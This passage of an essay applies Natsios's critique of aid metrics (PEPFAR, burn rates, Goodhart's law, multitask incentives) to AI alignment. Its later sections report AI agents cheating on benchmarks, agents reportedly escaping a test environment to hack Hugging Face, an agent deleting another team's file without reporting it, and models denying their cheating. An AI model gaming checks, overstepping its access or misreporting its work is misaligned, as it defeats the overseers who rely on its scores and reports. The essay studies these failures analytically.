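In 2010 Natsios warned that PEPFAR and the malaria program would collapse if Washington cut their funding, because no local institutions supported them. The 2025 cuts only partly tested this prediction. PEPFAR had changed since its early years, when the journalist Laurie Garrett criticized it for neglecting local health systems and Congress responded by requiring more work on them. The cuts were also so abrupt that even a capable ministry would have struggled to replace staff and supplies in time.

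The best-known death tolls from US aid cuts are projections. *The Impact of Two Decades of Humanitarian and Development Assistance*, by da Silva, Anderle and colleagues, looks ahead to 2030, and i-Base reported on the research in *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*. Several of the same researchers had earlier projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 from the loss of USAID funding, with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million. An online counter's figure of about 193,000 deaths by mid-April 2025 was also an estimate.

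The projection of 14 million deaths can't show whether the programs were sustainable, because its method largely assumes that they were not. The researchers projected conditions such as income and health spending for each country, then used the past relationship between USAID funding and mortality to estimate the effect of removing that funding. They did not account for the possibility that a government would take over the clinics. The method would therefore predict the same effect in two similar countries, even if aid had strengthened the health ministry in one and bypassed it in the other.

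Reports of lost services are more direct evidence. One survey estimated that aid no longer reached 79 million people whom programs had aimed to help. Both this estimate and Morris's account of local organizations fit Natsios's warning about dependence. Testing Natsios's argument also requires comparing ministry-run programs with contractor-run ones to see which kept going. South Africa would be an obvious place to look, because American money went into capacity there from the start.

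PEPFAR's numbers may have made it more durable in another way. The Center for Global Development argued in 2026 that impact data had helped save the program. A program that depends on American money can't last without political support in Washington, although that support is no substitute for a working health ministry.

### Remedies and their critics

Natsios would evaluate service delivery, institution building and policy reform by different methods. For the programs he would exempt from short-term indicators, he prefers field impact evaluations, in which a team, usually working in several countries, interviews the people a program was meant to help. These evaluations would replace OMB's ratings, the F office's indicators and the auditors' program reviews. He would also have overseers rely less on spending rates and give programs in fragile states more time.

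He also wants officers in the field to make more of the decisions. A USAID officer with technical expertise would design a project to last as long as their posting and manage it to the end. An evaluation would then count toward the officer's promotion and bonuses. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because postings usually last only a few years and Natsios says institution building often takes longer. An officer whose promotion depended on the final evaluation would have good reason to choose a project with quick results.

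When Devpolicy discussed the essay, one reader commented that Natsios never says how to measure institutional capacity. Another suggested measures for malaria programs, including the number, qualifications and stability of local staff, and whether they had the resources to analyze their own data. Officials could collect most of this information every year. It would not prove that a ministry could manage alone, but it would give early warning if the ministry clearly could not.

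The reader who raised the problem of capacity also noted that aid agencies have a poor record of overseeing themselves. Natsios partly answers this by proposing to put the evaluators in the inspector general's office to keep them independent. Kelemen and Knutsen recommend some monitoring of democracy aid because leaders then find it harder to use the money for patronage, but they warn that too much monitoring can cancel out the benefits.

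William Easterly, an economist and well-known critic of aid, called the idea that aid can accomplish development a "delusion" in a 2007 passage that Devpolicy quotes. He wanted aid to pay for "piecemeal steps" toward particular tasks. If he is right, PEPFAR is close to what aid should be, and a bias toward measurable work does much less damage than Natsios thinks. The weak results of democracy aid since 2001 give Easterly some support, but its stronger results in the 1990s count against such a sweeping view.

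### When discretion works better than control

Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, examined when aid agencies gain from trusting their field staff, as Natsios would have them do. His data covered more than 9,000 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries. He converted the agencies' ratings of their projects to a six-point scale. He scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1, using international surveys of how securely it was funded and how readily it gave up control. He used an index of state fragility as a proxy for how unpredictable each country was.

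Agencies grade their projects by different standards, so Honig compared each agency's projects only with one another. His model, in simplified form, was:

project success = (*a* × fragility) + (*b* × fragility × autonomy) + the agency's usual rating + other influences

He found a positive *b*, which means that an agency's rating falls less as a country becomes more fragile if the agency has more autonomy. The predicted rating fell by more than half a point for the least autonomous agency between a country like Armenia and a much more fragile one like Nigeria, but by only about 0.06 points for the most autonomous.

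The result does not show that autonomous agencies perform better overall. The sample of nine agencies is small, and the agencies may differ in other ways that affect their work in fragile states. The agencies produced many of the ratings themselves, although the result held when Honig accounted for who did the rating. USAID was not among the nine, and he studied it through interviews. It ranked 30th of 33 agencies on his autonomy scale, while Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) ranked second.

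In the mid-2000s USAID and DFID both tried to improve local government in South Africa. USAID's project began with training sessions and counted the people who attended, or "bums on seats", as one interviewee put it. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they would report on. Honig's interviewees saw little benefit from the training, while DFID's advisers changed some municipal practices. He does not consider the British project an overwhelming success, and a comparison of two projects can't rule out other reasons for the difference.

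Honig accepts that tight control can work better where a task follows a standard procedure. Discretion becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly, or when staff need local knowledge that they can't easily prove to headquarters. *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, which summarizes research on more than 14,000 projects, also reports that autonomy helped more in fragile states and in some harder kinds of work. These conditions are a better guide than Natsios's principle to how much freedom a program needs, because two parts of the same program can need different amounts. PEPFAR could have kept strict rules and counts for dispensing drugs while giving its field officers much more freedom in how they worked with health ministries.

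## How the case fits Goodhart's law and bears on AI

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. The burn rate fits this well. Hiring staff and buying supplies takes money, so spending is a fair sign of a program's progress as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Once OMB asked for the figure every month, officers could raise it by choosing large contractors, and a high figure became a much weaker sign of progress.

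*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pursuing a metric can fail. The burn rate is closest to the one it calls causal, because progress causes spending, not the other way around. The paper also allows that a metric can be useful up to a point, and OMB's question may have exposed some stalled projects before officers adapted to it.

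Campbell's law is broader than Goodhart's. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that using an indicator to make decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Using the burn rate did both, since it changed who ran the programs. Natsios quotes a military example from Colin Powell's memoir. After 48 hours in South Vietnam, McNamara concluded that every quantitative measurement showed the United States was winning. Powell, who was serving there, recalled the counting of bodies and secure hamlets as something officers "knew was nonsense, even as we did it".

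Powell's story differs from what the sociologist Robert Merton called the displacement of goals, because the officers who protested against the burn rate had not mistaken spending for development. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Merton described officials who first follow rules as a means to an end and later come to value the rules for their own sake. Devpolicy applied this idea to USAID, and Natsios accuses the overseers of "turning the means into an end". The difference matters for reform because, if OMB stopped asking for the figure, officers who had only responded to pressure could change course quickly, while officers who had absorbed the rules might not.

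### Dividing effort between two tasks

An agency can drift toward countable programs even when its numbers are accurate. It can count vaccinated children perfectly and still neglect the health ministry. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this pattern in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When a worker has several tasks that compete for effort, and some are easier to measure than others, rewarding the measurable one draws effort away from the rest. An employer may then do better by paying a flat salary, even when a good measure of one task is available.

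Natsios's years in disaster relief offer a small piece of evidence. From 1989 to 1992 his bureau worked in civil wars and failed states, where accounting for money was difficult, yet Beckington never troubled it. Natsios later attributed this to the popularity of relief work and its quick, measurable results. If he is right, officers in long-term programs faced a risk that those in relief programs did not. But popularity alone could explain why Beckington left the bureau alone, since an inspector general gains little by attacking famine relief.

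A numerical example shows how much such a drift can cost. An officer has 10 units of effort to divide between measured work, *m*, and unmeasured work, *u*. The true value of the work is:

value = 2√*m* + 4√*u*

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. Effort is best divided when the last unit adds the same amount to each task, which happens when *u* is four times *m*.

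| How the officer works | *m* | *u* | Measured part | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 14.1 |
| Only measured work | 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| One unit returned to unmeasured work | 9 | 1 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Two units lost to reporting, the rest divided well | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 12.6 |

If the agency rewards only *m*, the measured part more than doubles and the agency's reports would show a great improvement, but true value falls by 55 percent. Returning a single unit to unmeasured work recovers almost half of the loss. USAID never gave up institution building completely, so the extreme case exaggerates what happened there.

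The last row represents the staff time that reporting takes. Losing a fifth of the officer's effort reduces value by about 11 percent, but the remaining work is still well chosen. Neither Goodhart's law nor the several-task model is needed to explain this loss.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If measured work has weight 4 and unmeasured work has weight 2, rewarding only *m* loses about 11 percent of the value instead of 55 percent. With equal weights, the loss is 29 percent. In general, for weights *a* on measured work and *b* on unmeasured work, the share of value that survives is *a*/√(*a*² + *b*²). Natsios thinks *b* is much larger than *a* in development, and Easterly would probably disagree. Much of Natsios's case therefore depends on which of them is right, and the model can't settle that.

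### When an incomplete goal becomes dangerous

The historian Jerry Muller drew on Natsios's essay in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), a general critique of managing by numbers. The essay is linked to AI research by a similar problem rather than by influence. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study much the same problem as Natsios, asking when pursuing an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than before. They relate their work to the economics of incomplete contracts, and their survey of earlier research does not mention Natsios.

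In their model, a person wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot a fixed goal that mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot keeps raising its score in any feasible way. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could have reduced that attribute further to get a higher score.

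The lowest possible level may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any such goal eventually makes the person as badly off as one cares to specify if two conditions hold:

- Trade-offs are bounded. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the feasible states that give the person at least a certain level of utility form a closed and bounded set, whatever that level is.
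- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

Diminishing returns help produce the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. If sensitivity falls toward zero as an attribute grows, and some technical assumptions hold, the robot ends up sacrificing things people need for gains they barely notice. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to maximize only the first two. Total utility rises at first and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the system is told to maximize.

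The officer in the example above cannot cause unlimited harm, because unmeasured effort can't go below zero and value stops falling at 6.3. Similarly, in much of the aid case, neglect leaves a ministry as weak as it was. PEPFAR's hiring of staff away from local hospitals is closer to the theorem, since it may have left them weaker than they would have been without the program.

The theorem also holds no matter how many attributes the goal includes, as long as it omits one that can fall far enough. So the F office could not have escaped the problem simply by adding indicators.

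Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant. A higher score then means a better world, but someone has to know which attributes to protect. In the second, the person regularly revises the goal to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement as long as those attributes are clearly more sensitive than the rest, the robot wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. It also assumes that the person can observe the state of the world at each review. An aid agency may not learn for years whether a ministry has become stronger, so frequent revision would help least with the work Natsios most wants to protect.

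### Getting what we can measure

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument about society as a whole in *What failure looks like*. He expected machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow-moving catastrophe. Machine learning finds whatever behavior scores well, so it can reduce reported crime more directly than it can prevent crime. As people hand more decisions to such systems, measured results could keep improving while people lose the ability to steer toward what they really want.

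USAID drifted toward measurable goals without any AI, which supports the premise that institutions do this but is not evidence that AI will widen the gap. In the comments on the post, Christiano wrote that people would most likely avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing a likely form of failure if they did not. Carl Shulman replied that such a halfway state would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse much of the damage.

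The aid case gives some reason to think that such problems are hard to correct. Senator Glenn gave a warning in 1992, but Washington still added indicators under the next two presidents. Recognizing the problem did little good while the people who demanded more numbers benefited from having them.

### Training on answers a computer can check

Christiano's concern is easier to study now that developers train many models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer, for example by running its code against tests, and training makes successful behavior more likely. For open-ended work, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes reward models as covering more kinds of work but being less reliable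 than direct checks. It proposes recasting open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. The difficulty remains in a milder form, because choosing a good answer is only a proxy for writing one.

Performance on checkable tasks has risen very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its original results, that length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models' judgment still lagged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff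 did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This resembles the contrast between health and governance programs, but it doesn't prove that checkable rewards caused the gap, because judgment may be harder to learn. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the effect of training more directly. They trained copies of a small language model in different ways, using the same number of prompts and the same optimization method, and then tested each copy on mathematics and open-ended conversation. In the conversation test, an AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of a reference model.

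| Training | Math problems solved | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Math problems with an automatic checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversations with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable math improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation itself did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3 percent. These were small models answering single questions, and the conversation score is itself a proxy. The AI judge and the reward model may share mistaken preferences, although the advantage of training on conversation persisted on another benchmark after a correction for length and formatting.

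The several-task model fits these results only in part. An officer who spends another hour on reports has one hour less for the ministry, but the AI model that trained on math also became better at conversation. Developers face the tradeoff instead, because they have to divide limited money, computing power and researchers' time. They have a strong reason to favor abilities that software can check, much as missions had reason to favor aid programs with quick results.

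### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which an AI system fools the check instead of doing the task, is the closest counterpart in AI to Goodhart's law. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the gap between score and goal for 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. Explicit instructions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version.

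Some cases have had consequences outside the test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to an evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.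 The stated goal was to free up space, and it left out the other team's work, which is the kind of omitted attribute Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

The wide range shows that training on rewards doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But a public ranking gives developers a new number to improve. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which guards against memorized answers. Keeping them private can't ensure that a model that behaves well in these scenarios will also behave well in very different work.

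### Where the analogy fails

Aid officers bring professional norms to their work and can object to a bad target, as some did at the burn-rate meetings. A central point of *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, is that when a contract leaves something out, people consider what their community would think wrong, whereas engineers would have to build that ability into AI.

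Current AI models follow norms against cheating unevenly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing any other agent do so. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Human norms also fail, as Powell's body counts show, so the difference between people and models is one of degree.

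A deeper difference is that a model acquires its aims partly from the measure itself during training. An indicator changes what an officer gains from a choice, but the officer may still know what the aid is for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines how this can go wrong when a system learns from human judgments. People value some things for themselves and others because they are useful, and a learning algorithm may not separate the two. In the paper's simple mathematical example, even slight confusion leads the system to the wrong end. This resembles Merton's displacement of goals, but it happens during training instead of over a career.

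Anthropic research from August 2026, which InternetUA also describes, found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. USAID is a weaker parallel. It hired many career officers for compliance work, so its reporting demands influenced who worked there.

Unlike aid agencies, AI developers can also run the same system again under different conditions and inspect what it did. Kouremetis could separate genuine passes from false ones by auditing 1,518 recorded attempts made under three sets of instructions. Nobody can repeat the Afghan constitutional conventions without the foreign advisers. This advantage is greatest where an auditor can recognize cheating. If a model recommends a research direction whose value won't be clear for years, its developers face much the same problem as a mission director evaluating a program to train judges.

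Natsios's remedy of more discretion and fewer short-term targets transfers poorly to AI. Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary works only if the worker will make a reasonable effort on both measured and unmeasured tasks without a bonus. Natsios can plausibly assume this of many aid officers, who argued for local ownership even when it hurt their figures. But if a faulty measure has shaped a model's aims, giving the model more freedom removes a constraint without correcting those aims. Developers would need good evidence of what the model does when nobody is scoring it before giving it that freedom.
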